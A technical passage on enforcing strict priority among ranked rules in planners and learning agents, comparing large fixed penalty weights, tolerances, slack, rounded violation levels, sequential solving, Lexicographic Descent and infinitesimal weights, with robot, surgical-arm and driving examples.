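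A learning agent has to estimate average scores from experience, and a rare, huge penalty makes those estimates so noisy that the noise can hide the effect of the lower rule, much as rounding did earlier. Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two crossings, each with a collision risk of 1 in 1,000, and one is 5 minutes faster. The crossings tie on collisions, so the ranking favours the faster one. With a collision penalty of M, the score of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 0.032M. To measure the difference between the crossings with a standard error of 1 minute, the robot needs about 0.002 × M² trips on each, which is 200,000 trips for M = 10,000 and 2 billion for M = 1 million.

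A larger penalty doesn't make collisions easier to discover either. After 1,000 trips on a crossing, there is a 37 percent chance that the robot has had no collisions there, in which case it estimates the risk as zero whatever M is.

When a collision does happen, it can distort the estimate for a long time. Many methods move an estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. With a fraction of 0.1 and M = 1 million, one collision lowers the estimate by about 100,000 points. This effect takes 94 more trips without a collision to fade below 5 points, the value of the faster crossing. The robot may never make those trips, because it now avoids that crossing.

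Methods that directly adjust action probabilities can get stuck similarly. Suppose the robot chooses the fast crossing with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so q starts at one half. In the simplest such method, a trip on the fast crossing changes θ by the learning rate times the trip's score times 1 − q. With a learning rate of 0.01 and M = 10,000, a collision lowers θ by 50, and q falls to about 2 × 10^-22, so the robot effectively never uses the fast crossing again. Collisions on the slow crossing can't correct this, because their effect on θ is proportional to q. A learning rate of 0.0001 would limit the change to 0.5, but saving 5 minutes would then change θ by only 0.00025.

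Designers often cap the size of each update to prevent such jumps, but a cap can cancel the priority the penalty was meant to enforce. Suppose the robot chooses between the fast crossing and a footbridge with no collision risk. It updates θ after every trip, and the designer limits the score times 1 − q to between −1 and 1. At q = 0.5, saving 5 minutes would count as 2.5 and a collision as 5,000, but the cap reduces both to a size of 1. The robot saves time on 999 trips for every collision, so it learns to use the crossing however large M is.

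Training programs often normalize rewards to a convenient scale by dividing them by the standard deviation of the rewards seen so far, which has a related effect. If trip scores vary by about 2 minutes before the first collision, a saving of 5 minutes counts as 2.5. One collision in 1,000 trips with M = 1 million raises the standard deviation to about 31,600, and the same saving then counts as 0.00016. The collision counts as about 32, and would still do so if M were a billion, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to M. A larger penalty therefore only shrinks the signal from the lower rules. If the program also caps normalized rewards at 10, a common setting, a collision with M = 1 million counts as about 316,000 points instead of a million.

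The rounding limit also applies to a neural network that predicts total scores in single precision. Near 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so the network cannot represent a 1-minute difference between two plans with predicted penalties that large.

Raising a penalty can still improve training when the weights are moderate, as it did for Hao's robot arm. That penalty rose 50-fold, from 0.2 to 10 points per step, but this is far below the thousands or millions that strict priority can require when violations are rare.

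## Why chosen actions jump when a violation measure shifts slightly

Strict priority can let a tiny difference in violation decide between plans, and this problem would remain even if a designer could give the top rule an enormous weight without numerical trouble. Halder and colleagues illustrate it with two plans. Plan A has violation amounts (3.005, 100) for rules 1 and 2, and plan B has (3.006, 2). Strict order picks A because A breaks rule 1 by 0.001 less, and it ignores the difference of 98 on rule 2. They call this comparison "overly sensitive". A weighted sum with weight M on rule 1 and 1 on rule 2 picks A only if 0.001M is greater than 98, so M must exceed 98,000.

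### How noise takes over the choice

Violation amounts usually come from sensors and predictions, so a difference of 0.001 between two plans may be due to error alone. Suppose each measurement of r_1 has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, ten times the true difference between the plans. The measured difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.014. It has the wrong sign 47 percent of the time, and strict order then picks the wrong plan, B.

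| Weight M on rule 1 | Share of choices that go to A | Chance that two independent choices differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 3,000 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 50% |
| Strict order | 53% | 50% |

With M = 1,000, A gets the better weighted sum only if noise makes it look better than B on rule 1 by more than 0.098. That is almost seven standard deviations from the true difference, so the weighted sum picks B practically every time. This choice is consistent, but wrong by the designer's ranking. Strict order correctly picks A slightly more than half the time. Compared with always picking B, strict order lowers the average violation of rule 1 by about 0.0005 and raises that of rule 2 from 2 to 54.

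As the weights approach strict priority, measurement noise increasingly determines which plan is chosen when plans nearly tie on the top rule. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error rate slowly, and the planner would need about 540 independent measurements of each plan to cut it from 47 to 5 percent.

Errors that affect both plans equally don't change which one is chosen. For example, a sensor that places an obstacle too close may add the same amount to r_1 for every plan. When the two plans' errors have a correlation of 0.99, strict order picks the wrong plan 24 percent of the time instead of 47 percent. Noise also has no effect if both plans satisfy rule 1 by a margin larger than the errors, since both violations are then exactly zero. Noise can change the choice when every plan has to break the rule, or when the best plans lie at its limit.

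### Jumps that any optimizer makes

Some jumps would happen even without ranked rules. A robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right, but not through it. If the left route scores 10.0 and the right one 10.1, a small change in the scene can make the robot switch routes, whatever the weights.

Such a jump changes the score little when it happens because the two plans have nearly equal scores. If every measurement of r_1 is within e of the truth, an optimizer that minimizes M r_1 + r_2 picks a plan whose true score is at most 2Me above the best. With e = 0.01, this limit is 20 points for M = 1,000 and 20,000 points for M = 1 million, which gives rule 2 hardly any protection. Under strict order, even the smallest error in measuring r_1 can cause a loss of any size on rule 2.

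Under strict priority, the chosen action can also jump where an optimizer with moderate weights would change it gradually. Suppose a hospital cart has to wait somewhere along a 10-metre corridor, and its motor is too loud for the neighbouring ward at every position x. The noise exceeds the limit by r_1 = 3 + ax decibels, where a is a very small slope that the cart has to estimate. The lower-priority objective is to wait in the middle of the corridor, which means minimizing J = (x − 5)².

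Under strict priority, the cart goes to 0 metres if a is 0.0001 and to 10 metres if a is −0.0001. The weighted sum puts the cart at x = 5 − Ma/2, or at the nearer end if this lies outside the corridor. With M = 1,000, the two positions are 4.95 and 5.05 metres, but with M = 100,000 they are again 0 and 10 metres. No obstacle divides the corridor, so the large weight alone causes the jump.

### Switching while replanning

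A system that replans chooses again in every cycle. If the noise is independent from cycle to cycle, strict order switches between A and B in about half the cycles, or about five times a second for a planner that runs ten times a second. Errors that change slowly cause fewer switches. If A passes an obstacle on the left and B passes it on the right, the robot can steer left, then right, and end up heading straight for the obstacle. Weights that are exact in one planning step but not in the next can add further switches.

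*The Irrational Machine* (2025) calls this behaviour action flip-flop and diagnoses it when at least two of four signs appear within a short window:

- the planned first step keeps changing while the two best plans differ in cost by no more than 1 to 3 percent
- the first steps alternate in an ABAB pattern
- the planner rewrites much of the start of its plan for a negligible gain
- the robot lingers at the decision point while replanning often

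A designer should not apply the cost test to a score with a very large weight. With M = 1 million, plans A and B score 3,005,100 and 3,006,002. These scores differ by 0.03 percent, which counts as a near-tie, even though one plan violates rule 2 fifty times as much as the other.

*Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) measured the effects of switching on a simulated robot that replans 20 times a second among pedestrians. In each cycle, the robot computes several plans that pass the pedestrians on different sides. When it always took the lowest-scoring plan, it kept switching between plans, and the optimizer more often failed to find a feasible one. When it kept to its previous way of passing for as long as possible, its trips took longer. The robot minimizes an ordinary score with collision avoidance as a hard limit, so any optimizer makes this kind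 of jump. Strict priority with noisy measurements would add to it.

Robot controllers often use strict priority, giving one task absolute precedence and letting the next use only the freedom of movement that remains. Tian, Namour and colleagues (2026), in *High-Precision RCM Motion for Ophthalmic Robotics via Hierarchical QP Control*, studied a six-joint arm that holds an instrument inside the eye. The top priority is to keep the instrument's shaft passing through a fixed entry point in the eye wall, and the next is to bring the tip to its target. The errors in both tasks must stay within 0.2 millimetres.

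In some positions, almost every movement that advances the tip would also push the shaft sideways against the eye wall. In a simplified version of this situation with one joint, if a permitted joint movement at speed 1 advances the tip at speed s, the joint must move at speed 1/s to advance the tip at speed 1. When s changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the commanded joint speed changes from 1,000 to −1,000. Speed limits make the command smaller, but it still reverses. A small penalty on joint speed removes the jump, but then the tip hardly moves.

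In the most severe simulated cases, the arm's joint command reversed by up to 179 degrees between control steps a fiftieth of a second apart. In one case study, the tip's jitter was 1.05 millimetres when the arm took the direct route to its target and 0.043 millimetres when a planner led it around the difficult positions. In a simulated test of 28 problems taken from recorded arm positions, the arm reached only 11 targets when it moved slowly along the direct route, compared with 25 when it took the detour.

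The jitter comes from lost freedom of movement, not sensor noise. Tian and colleagues found that the arm's least controllable direction turned rapidly in the cases with the most jitter, but they treat this as an indicator, not a proven cause. The jitter appears only when the tolerance on the top rule is tight, because a looser tolerance lets the shaft deviate briefly while the tip moves on. Their remedy keeps the same ranking and gives the controller an easier route to follow.

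A robot's commands can also jump because the order of its priorities changes during operation. *Energy-Aware Hierarchical Control of Joint Velocities* (2023) notes that an earlier strict-hierarchy framework produced discontinuous control signals whenever it reordered the priorities.

### Ties with a tolerance

One remedy is to treat two plans as tied on rule 1 unless their violations of it differ by more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, plans A and B tie on rule 1 and B wins on rule 2. Noise of the size assumed above would reverse this choice only about 3 times in 10,000.

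When there are three or more plans, the tolerance rule can leave no best plan. For example, suppose the tolerance on rule 1 is 1, and three plans violate rules 1 and 2 by (0, 3), (0.8, 2) and (1.6, 1). The second plan beats the first because they tie on rule 1 and it does better on rule 2. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third, because its violation of rule 1 is smaller by 1.6, which is more than the tolerance. Each plan therefore loses to another.

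A program that goes through the list and keeps the winner of each comparison still returns an answer, but which one depends on the order of the list. If it starts with (0, 3) and then considers (0.8, 2) and (1.6, 1), it returns (1.6, 1). If it considers (0, 3) last, it returns (0, 3). No weighted sum or other numerical score can reproduce these preferences, because ranking by score never produces a cycle.

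Tolerances can also let violations build up. Suppose a system replans repeatedly, each time comparing its current plan only with slightly different ones. It can move from (0, 100) to (0.8, 99), then to (1.6, 98), and so on. After ten steps it violates rule 1 by 8 units, although each step added only 0.8, which is within the tolerance of 1.

A tolerance is safer when there are only two candidates, because a ranking could contain a cycle only if it had three or more. Hajieghrary and colleagues compared planners two at a time in their August study, and the verdicts for their monitored planner did not change when they made all the tolerances ten times larger.

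### Slack measured from the best plan

The planner can avoid the cycle by keeping every plan whose violation of rule 1 is within a fixed slack of the lowest available, instead of comparing plans in pairs. The learning agents of Skalse and colleagues do this with their tolerance τ. With a slack of 1, the planner keeps (0, 3) and (0.8, 2), then picks (0.8, 2) because it violates rule 2 less. The order of the list doesn't affect the choice. In any single decision, the violation of rule 1 increases by at most the slack.

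Slack also removes the jump in the corridor, making the cart's position change continuously with the slope a. If the cart may exceed the lowest noise level by 0.01 decibels, it waits in the middle as long as a is between −0.002 and 0.002. For slopes above 0.002, it waits at 0.01/a metres, which is 2.5 metres for a = 0.004. For slopes below −0.002, it moves towards the other end in the same way.

When the planner chooses among separate plans, its choice still jumps at the edge of the slack. If (0.8, 2) worsens to (1.01, 2), the planner drops it and returns to (0, 3). The choice can also depend on a plan the planner does not pick. If (0, 3) becomes unavailable, the lowest violation is 0.8, so (1.6, 1) falls within the slack and the planner picks it.

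The slack must account for the number of plans as well as the noise. If 100 plans have the same true r_1 and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest measurement is on average 0.025 below the true value. A slack of 0.02 would keep only about a third of these equally good plans, and noise would determine which ones.

Slack is easy to add to sequential solving. The driving planner in *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints* (Halder, Christ and Althoff, 2023) solves sequentially without slack. In one scene, the car had to break the safe-distance rule by a scaled amount of 0.04, and every later step kept that limit. A designer who wanted slack could raise the limit to 0.05. The extra 0.01 would be an explicit measure of how much of the higher-priority rule the designer will give up.

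### Rounding violations into levels

To address strict order's sensitivity to small changes, Halder and colleagues round violations to fixed levels, then combine the levels into one score by bit shifting. They argue that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h is practically the same, whereas exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. Fixed levels cannot produce preference cycles, because two plans that each share a level with a third also share it with each other.

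If two plans' violations of the first rule on which they differ round to different levels, rounding preserves the plans' order. If the violations round to the same level, the lower rules decide. Those rules may confirm the original order, invert it, or leave the plans tied, which Halder and colleagues call relaxation. If rounding only relaxes the order, the plan that was best before rounding is still among the best afterward, though others may tie with it, whereas an inversion can exclude it.

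In the blocked-lane scene, rounding inverts the order of two plans that pass the broken-down vehicle without returning to the lane. Under strict order, the plan with the larger lane violation ranks above the other because it makes slightly more progress. Both progress violations lie between 5 and 7, which is a single level in this example, so after rounding the plan with the smaller lane violation ranks higher. Rounding also inverts the order of plans A and B whenever 3.005 and 3.006 share a level. Both inversions are intended, because they let a large gain on the lower rule outweigh a trivial loss on the higher one.

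How well rounding protects against noise depends on where the boundaries between levels fall. If a level runs from 2.95 to 3.05, A and B are both well inside it, and the planner practically always picks B. If there is a boundary at 3, both plans are just 0.005 above it. In 22 percent of cases, noise then puts A below the boundary and B above it, and the planner picks A. Rounding moves the jump from the point where two plans tie to the boundary between two levels.

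One level boundary is always at zero, since level 0 means full compliance. Suppose two plans run exactly along the limit of rule 1, with true violations (0, 100) and (0, 2). With the same noise, strict order picks the worse plan 37.5 percent of the time. Wide levels reduce this only to 25 percent, because noise alone can raise a plan to level 1. To avoid these errors, the planner has to keep some distance from the limit.

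Halder and colleagues tested how many violation levels are enough in a simplified problem. A point moves along a line in eight steps of at most 1.35 units, and each of eight ranked rules applies to one step. The rules alternately require the point to be below a threshold or to be at or above one. An error on a high rule therefore carries over to the lower ones. They divided violations from 0 to 10 into equal levels and calculated the best plans exactly, with and without rounding. For each rule, they measured how far the violation under rounding could exceed what strict order requires, then averaged this excess over the rules.

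With five levels per rule, each 2.5 units wide, the average excess in one example was 0.9. The rounded solution broke rule 2 more than necessary, which let it satisfy rule 3. The researchers then raised the total number of levels from 8 to 160 and tried 10,000 random ways of dividing each total among the rules. The best division they found gave smaller errors as the total grew. With fewer than 40 levels in total, giving the higher-priority rules more levels worked better than dividing the levels evenly. With 40 or more, an even division worked better than giving more levels to either the higher-priority or the lower-priority rules.

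In a larger test with 10,000 scenarios and randomly drawn thresholds, adding levels reduced the average error for every method of division. Halder and colleagues conclude that a limited number of levels can come close to the strict solution.

Their experiment had no measurement noise, which is a reason to use fewer levels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a violation at a random point on the scale is put in the wrong level about 8 percent of the time when levels are 0.1 wide, and 39 percent of the time when they are 0.02 wide. Finer levels therefore bring back the sensitivity that levels were meant to remove. A designer should make levels much wider than the measurement error, but narrow enough that differences within a level don't matter.

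### A cost for changing plans

Tolerances, slack and levels all leave a boundary where the choice flips, and it can still flip repeatedly when a plan is near that boundary. Many planners therefore favour the plan they are already following. *The Irrational Machine* recommends keeping the previous choice unless a clearly better plan appears. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) adds a penalty to any new way of passing, and switches only if the new one still scores better or the old one has become infeasible. In *FORTE* (2026), the robot keeps its previous path while that path's risk stays below a fixed threshold.

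Other planners favor the previous choice by reducing its objective value, which they minimize. *SHINE* (2024) multiplies a route's objective value by a factor below 1 if the route passes people in the same way as before. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* does the same with a factor of 0.75, which kept the optimization feasible most often. A new way of passing then replaces the old one only if its objective value is more than 25 percent lower. In tests with real people, a robot with this kind of planner still changed sides when a pedestrian did, so a preference for the old plan need not stop the robot from reacting.

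A percentage discount is dangerous if the score contains a very large weight. Suppose M = 1 million and a robot is following plan A when a new plan with violations (2.3, 2) appears. The new plan is much better on both rules and scores 2,300,002, but the discount lowers A's score from 3,005,100 to about 2,253,800, so the robot keeps A. The pedestrian planner doesn't have this problem because it treats collision avoidance as a hard limit and leaves it out of the score.

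A fixed penalty for changing plans has a related problem. With M = 1 million, noise in the comparison of A and B has a standard deviation of about 14,000 points. A penalty of 50,000 would prevent most switches, but it would also block a change that reduces the rule 2 violation by 49,000 units without worsening rule 1. A penalty small enough to allow such changes would be too small to stop switches caused by noise on rule 1. The July planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues penalizes changes in steering and acceleration relative to the first control of the previous cycle. These penalties belong to the performance objective, so they can smooth the drive but cannot prevent a switch that offers a real gain on a safety rule with a weight of 10^8.

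A penalty for changing plans has no good rank in a strict order. If it ranks below rule 1, it can't prevent switches caused by noise in the measure of rule 1. If it ranks above rule 1, the robot never changes its plan to reduce a violation of rule 1, however large. The designer can solve this by also grouping violations of rule 1 into levels or allowing some slack. The planner then discards plans that are clearly worse on rule 1 before weighing the penalty against the lower rules. This prevents most of the switching and increases the violation of rule 1 by no more than the slack or the width of a level.

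A planner can also delay the choice between manoeuvres. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) describes a planner that keeps the first part of the previous motion when it replans, so the car's next movement does not change abruptly. While the planner is undecided between two manoeuvres, it can combine them into one motion that suits both equally well. Under strict priority, it may reject this compromise if it breaks rule 1 by even slightly more than one of the two manoeuvres would, so delaying the choice also requires some tolerance on that rule.

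## Methods that avoid a fixed large weight

A designer can avoid a fixed large weight by solving for the rules one at a time, by letting the weights grow apart during a single search, or by using weights smaller than every positive real number. These methods require more of the solver, but they don't need the ranges, resolutions or multipliers that determine how large a fixed weight must be.

### What sequential solving guarantees

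Sequential solving finds the lexicographically best plan if the solver finds the true minimum at every stage. This holds whatever the shape of the set of plans, including the disc, for which no finite weight is exact.

Cococcioni and colleagues give an example with three objectives to maximize, in order of priority: 8x + 12y, then 14x + 10y, then x + y. The available plans form a polygon, and the first objective reaches its maximum of 840 along the whole side between the corners (0, 70) and (30, 50). The second objective is 700 at (0, 70) and 920 at (30, 50), so the second stage picks (30, 50). Only one plan is left, so the solver can skip the third stage.

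### The cost of the extra stages

Each stage adds one constraint, which modestly increases the computation needed to solve a linear program. *Green-LLM* (2025), which allocates language-model workloads among computing sites, gives a worst-case computing time proportional to the number of objectives.

Halder and colleagues' 2023 planner controls only the car's speed along a fixed path, which lets the solver find the global optimum at each stage. With five rules and a comfort objective, it solves six problems in 0.33 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for a single weighted solve. The researchers tuned the weighted planner, which had one weight per rule, to match the sequential planner on one scene. In 832 of 1,780 scenes, the weighted planner broke at least one rule more than necessary.

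If time runs out, the 2023 planner can return the plan from the last completed stage. In one scene, the plan after the fifth rule had a comfort cost of 19.25. The final stage lowered this to 6.03 without changing the result on any rule, so stopping before that stage would have reduced only comfort.

In April 2026, Halder and colleagues published harder experiments, with twelve rules and a car that could also steer. Sequential solving took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 for the single bit-shifted score, and found no feasible plan in 51.3 percent of the 1,750 scenarios. In the rest, its plans were almost exactly as good as those from the single score. The sequential version discarded every sampled trajectory that missed a level fixed at an earlier stage, and sometimes no trajectory was left. These failures came from the search, because a feasible plan exists at every stage: the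 plan from the previous stage meets all the constraints. A solver that carried that plan forward would always have a feasible plan to return.

The solver can also affect how sequential solving compares with a big-M penalty. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* gave both methods five minutes to schedule 200 repairs for 40 teams. With a standard formulation, sequential solving completed on average 78 percent less repair time than the best known schedules, and the big-M method 39 percent less. According to the paper, this was partly because the many equivalent schedules slow the solver. With column generation, which builds the schedule from whole routes and adds promising routes during the solve, the average shortfalls were 0.26 percent for sequential solving and 0.76 percent for big-M. On problems with 150 repairs, column generation matched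 the best known repair time in 13 of 15 cases with sequential solving and in 9 with big-M.

The solver did not prove any of these larger schedules optimal, so the guarantee of sequential solving did not apply. The second stage preserved only the best repair time the first had found. A planner with a time limit may have to accept this, but strict priority is then not guaranteed.

The paper also describes a scheduler that could not use weights. It had to satisfy crew members in strict order of seniority, with one objective per person, so the weights would have grown exponentially with the size of the crew. The researchers solved the objectives in sequence but allowed fractional assignments at some stages to save time. When these had no whole-number equivalent, the program had to go back and revise earlier stages.

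### Slack at each level

A constraint that holds a rule's violation exactly at its minimum leaves the next stage little or no room, so designers often add slack. *Green-LLM* multiplies the best value of each earlier objective by 1 + ε. This works for costs that are always well above zero, but not for violation amounts. With ε = 0.05, a rule whose lowest violation is 100 gets a slack of 5, while a rule that the system can fully satisfy gets none. A fixed amount of slack for each rule avoids this problem.

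The 2023 planner of Halder and colleagues needs no slack for rules it can satisfy by a wide margin. Later stages only have to avoid breaking such a rule, so they can use up the margin. In the scene described above, the margin for the rule against impeding traffic was 0.87 after that rule's own stage and 0.38 in the final plan.

A small slack can have a large effect on the lower rules. In the disc example, where the lexicographically best point is (0, 1), a slack of 0.01 on rule 1 lets rule 2 fall from 1 to about 0.86. Even a solver tolerance of a millionth lowers rule 2 by 0.0014. The later stages also use all the slack for any gain, however small, because they no longer minimize the higher rule. A designer should therefore allow only as much slack as would be acceptable even if the lower rules gained almost nothing from it.

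A planner can also apply the ranking within a single search. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) presents LexSST, which builds a tree of possible motions by trying random controls. The planner it extends keeps only the best motion found to each small neighbourhood. With ranked objectives, this could discard a motion that is slightly worse on the first objective and much better on the second. LexSST keeps several motions per neighbourhood, none of which is better than another on both objectives, and treats values within a user-set tolerance as equal. Razzaq and colleagues prove that, for two ranked objectives, the result approaches a near-optimal plan as the search continues, if a solution with some clearance exists.

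### When an early stage commits to a poor plan

The guarantee of sequential solving assumes that each stage finds a global minimum. In nonconvex problems, a gradient-based solver may stop at a local minimum, and later stages must then preserve the value it reached.

A toy problem from Penlington and colleagues shows how this can happen even when the first stage does its job perfectly. A plan is a point (x, y) with both coordinates between −2 and 2, and the rules are

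- rule 1: r_1 = (y² − 1)²
- rule 2: r_2 = (x − 1)² + (y − 2)²

Rule 1 is satisfied (r_1 = 0) along two horizontal valleys, y = 1 and y = −1, with a ridge between them at y = 0. The lexicographically best plan is (1, 1), where r_2 = 1. If a gradient-based solver starts at (−1.5, −1.5), the first stage takes it to the lower valley. The second stage must keep r_1 at zero, so it can move along the valley but not over the ridge. The solver ends at (1, −1), where r_2 = 9. This happens from every starting point below the ridge, which is half of them.

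A global solver would find (1, 1), but it often requires too much computation for real planners. Hajieghrary and colleagues' monitored planner has the same weakness whenever it falls back on sequential solving.

### Letting the weights separate gradually

Lexicographic Descent keeps all the rules in the score throughout the search. Penlington and colleagues first posted the method in September 2024 and have since rewritten the paper. The score is a weighted sum in which rule 1 always has weight 1 and the weights of lower-priority rules shrink. In the published tests, rule i has weight 1/λ^(i−1), so λ is the ratio between the weights of neighbouring rules.

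The method requires the ratio between each weight and the next to grow without limit. Every pair of plans therefore ends up in the right order eventually. The loop has three steps:

1. Choose a starting plan and weights that are close together.
2. Take one or more steps with an ordinary solver, such as gradient descent, to lower the weighted sum.
3. Increase the ratio between the weights, and return to step 2 from the plan just reached.

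Penlington and colleagues prove that the plans approach the set of stationary points of rule 1, where no small permitted change reduces the rule's violation to first order. Shrinking a lower rule's weight can't raise the score, because violations are never negative. Each round of solver steps lowers the score by an amount that depends on the remaining slope, and the score can't fall below zero, so the slope must shrink to zero. The lower rules contribute less to the slope as their weights shrink to zero, so rule 1's slope must also approach zero.

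This result holds no matter how many solver steps the method takes between weight changes. But it requires smooth rules and a bounded set of plans, and it doesn't cover sets that obstacles make nonconvex. A stationary point can also be a poor local minimum or lie on a ridge. In the toy problem, every point with y = −1, 0 or 1 is stationary for rule 1, so the theorem alone doesn't determine which valley the search reaches or where in the valley it stops.

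### Why fast separation strands the lower rules

Where rule 1 is flat, only the lower rules can move the plan. Each step moves it by at most the step size times the lower rules' weights times their steepest slope. If the weights shrink fast enough, the total distance moved is finite and may be too short to reach a good plan.

In the toy problem, rule 1 doesn't depend on x, so rule 2 alone has to move the plan to x = 1. Suppose λ = 1.1^k after k weight changes, with one solver step per change. Rule 2's weights then add up to only 10, even over infinitely many steps. The step size is about 1/46, so each step shortens the remaining horizontal distance by a fraction equal to 2/46 times rule 2's current weight. Together, the steps remove about 36 percent of the initial distance. A plan that starts at x = −1.5 stops near x = −0.6, however long the solver runs.

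Penlington and colleagues compared this schedule with two slower ones, using 10,000 random starting points and a million solver steps. They counted a run as successful if it ended within 0.05 of (1, 1).

| λ after k changes | Weight on rule 2 after 24 changes | Weight after a million changes | Successful starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1^k | 0.10 | practically 0 | 2.5% |
| 1 + 0.1k | 0.29 | 0.00001 | 73.5% |
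| (k + 1)^(1/4) | 0.45 | 0.03 | 100% |

With the first schedule, a run can succeed only if it starts within about 0.08 of x = 1. About 4 percent of starting points are that close, and some runs from those points still end in the wrong valley.

The weights in the two slower schedules add up to infinity, so every run reaches x = 1. The plan crosses the ridge more often with the third schedule than with the second, because the third lowers rule 2's weight more slowly. While that weight is above about 0.30, the weighted sum has only one stationary point, in the upper valley, and descent from any starting point leads there. Below 0.30, a local minimum appears in the lower valley. The second schedule falls below 0.30 after 24 changes, before plans that start below about y = −0.9 have crossed the ridge. The third takes 121 changes, which gives all of these plans time to cross.

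However, the slowest schedule is less accurate on rule 1. After a million steps, rule 2 still has a weight of 0.03, which keeps the plan at about y = 1.008 instead of exactly 1. Penlington and colleagues also caution that slow separation may not work on other problems, because the single stationary point at the start may lead to a poor local minimum.

They suggest a schedule in which the lowest rule's weight times the number of solver steps at each change, summed over all changes, is infinite. This rules out the kind of stranding described above but doesn't guarantee the best plan, and it takes many steps when the ranking is long. With λ = (k + 1)^a and one step per change, n rules require a to be at most 1/(n − 1). Neighbouring weights then take at least 10,000 steps to reach a ratio of 10 with the five rules in their driving tests, and at least 100 billion with twelve rules.

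### Driving tests of Lexicographic Descent

Penlington and colleagues tested the method on traffic scenes from Waymo's driving data. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, were to avoid collisions, stay on the correct carriageway, obey the speed limit, arrive on time and keep to the lane. The car replanned every 0.1 seconds, looking 4 seconds ahead. Lexicographic Descent and sequential solving each used 480 gradient descent steps per plan, but sequential solving had to divide its steps among the five rules.

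The two methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenes. Lexicographic Descent had lower average violations on all five rules, but a few scenes account for most of the difference. In two of them, sequential solving reached a plan that broke a rule, drove off the road and stopped, and the later stages couldn't undo this.

The researchers then constructed a scene to expose this weakness. A traffic jam blocks the car's lane, and a vehicle from the free lane on the left cuts in ahead and brakes. The car can satisfy the top three rules by waiting behind the jam or by moving into the free lane. Moving is lexicographically better because it brings the car closer to its destination, and arrival outranks lane keeping. The researchers varied the car's starting position and speed to create 15 versions of the scene, and both methods began every plan from scratch.

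Sequential solving stayed behind the jam in all 15 cases. Lexicographic Descent changed lanes in 14 and had the better result in 13. In one of the two failures, the car exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 m/s for 0.2 seconds. In the other, the vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder.

Averaged over the 15 versions, sequential solving violated each of the top three rules less. Its average violation was zero for the carriageway and speed limit rules, and its collision measure, which includes keeping a clearance, was 0.00006 compared with 0.0038. A designer who cares most about rare failures on high-priority rules could reasonably prefer the planner that waited. The 15 versions all come from one scene, so they show that sequential solving can get stuck but don't measure how often this happens.

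The driving tests used λ = (k + 1)^(1/8). After 480 steps, each rule's weight was only about 2.2 times the next rule's, and the top weight was about 22 times the lowest. A ratio of 10 between neighbouring weights would take 100 million steps. The plans therefore came from a weighted sum with moderate weight ratios, far from the theorem's limit. The tests support keeping every rule in the search, but they provide little evidence about strict priority.

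### Weights smaller than every positive number

Infinitesimal weights remove the exchange rate altogether. Let h be a positive number smaller than every positive real number. No finite multiple of h adds up to 1, and no finite multiple of h² adds up to h. Apart from this, ordinary arithmetic applies:

- (3 + 5h) + (1 − 2h) = 4 + 3h
- (3 + 5h) × (2 + h) = 6 + 13h + 5h²

The first coefficient that differs, starting with the ordinary part, determines which of two such numbers is greater. For example, 4 + h is greater than 3 + 1,000,000h.

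Cococcioni and colleagues give the first objective weight 1, the second h and the third h². They write h as 1 divided by an infinite number called grossone. In their three-objective example, the two corners that tie on the first objective score

- (0, 70): 840 + 700h + 70h²
- (30, 50): 840 + 920h + 80h²

The second score is higher by 220h + 10h², so (30, 50) wins. A third corner, (45, 30), scores slightly higher on the second objective, at 930, but only 720 on the first. That is 120 less than (30, 50), and no gain in the h term can make up for it. An ordinary weight between 0 and 12 on the second objective would also have protected the first here, but with an infinitesimal weight the designer doesn't have to calculate that range.

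Debreu's theorem doesn't apply to these scores because they aren't real numbers, so they can represent lexicographic order over continuous violations. A computer stores each score as a list of ordinary numbers, one for each rule. Because the rules' penalties are kept separate, a large violation of the top rule can't cause rounding to erase differences in violations of lower rules.

Cococcioni and colleagues prove that, for linear programs with a bounded set of plans, the weighted problem has the same solutions as the lexicographic one. They solve it once, with a modified simplex method that moves from corner to corner as long as the score improves. At (0, 70), the best available move improves the score at a rate of 7.33h + 0.33h². The modified method treats this rate as positive and moves on to (30, 50), whereas an ordinary solver with a tiny real weight in place of h could treat it as zero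 and stop.

The method found the right answer in 13 iterations on a problem with five objectives and in 29 on one with ten, but these were small test problems based on cubes. Standard solvers can't handle infinitesimal numbers, so each solution method has to be rewritten to use them. Each score also needs one number per rule, and multiplying two scores takes more operations than there are rules. Rounding is still a problem within each coefficient. If two plans should tie at 840 but one comes out as 840.0000000001, that error outweighs any difference on the lower-priority objectives, unless the solver uses a tolerance.

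Penlington and colleagues cite later papers, from 2022 and 2024, that extend the approach to quadratic objectives and to linear programs with whole-number variables, but driving problems are usually neither linear nor quadratic. Infinitesimal weights also keep the sensitivity to noise described in the previous section, because they reproduce strict priority exactly.

### The methods compared

| Method | Guarantee | Number of solves | What the designer must supply | Known failure |
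|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed large weight | Best plan, if the weight is above the threshold | 1 | Ranges and resolutions, or multipliers | Sometimes no finite weight is enough; very large ones cause numerical trouble |
| Sequential solving | Best plan, if every stage finds a global minimum | Up to 1 per rule, plus 1 for performance | Nothing | An early stage can commit to a poor local solution |
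| Sequential solving with slack | Each higher rule stays within its slack, under the same condition | Same | A slack for each rule | Later stages use the whole slack for any gain |
| Bit-shifted levels | Exact order of the rounded violations | 1 | Boundaries between levels | Rounding can reverse the original order; the score has no useful slope |
| Monitored single solve | None between checks | 1, plus a sequential solve when the check fails | Calibrated weights | The check missed 45% of failures in tests |
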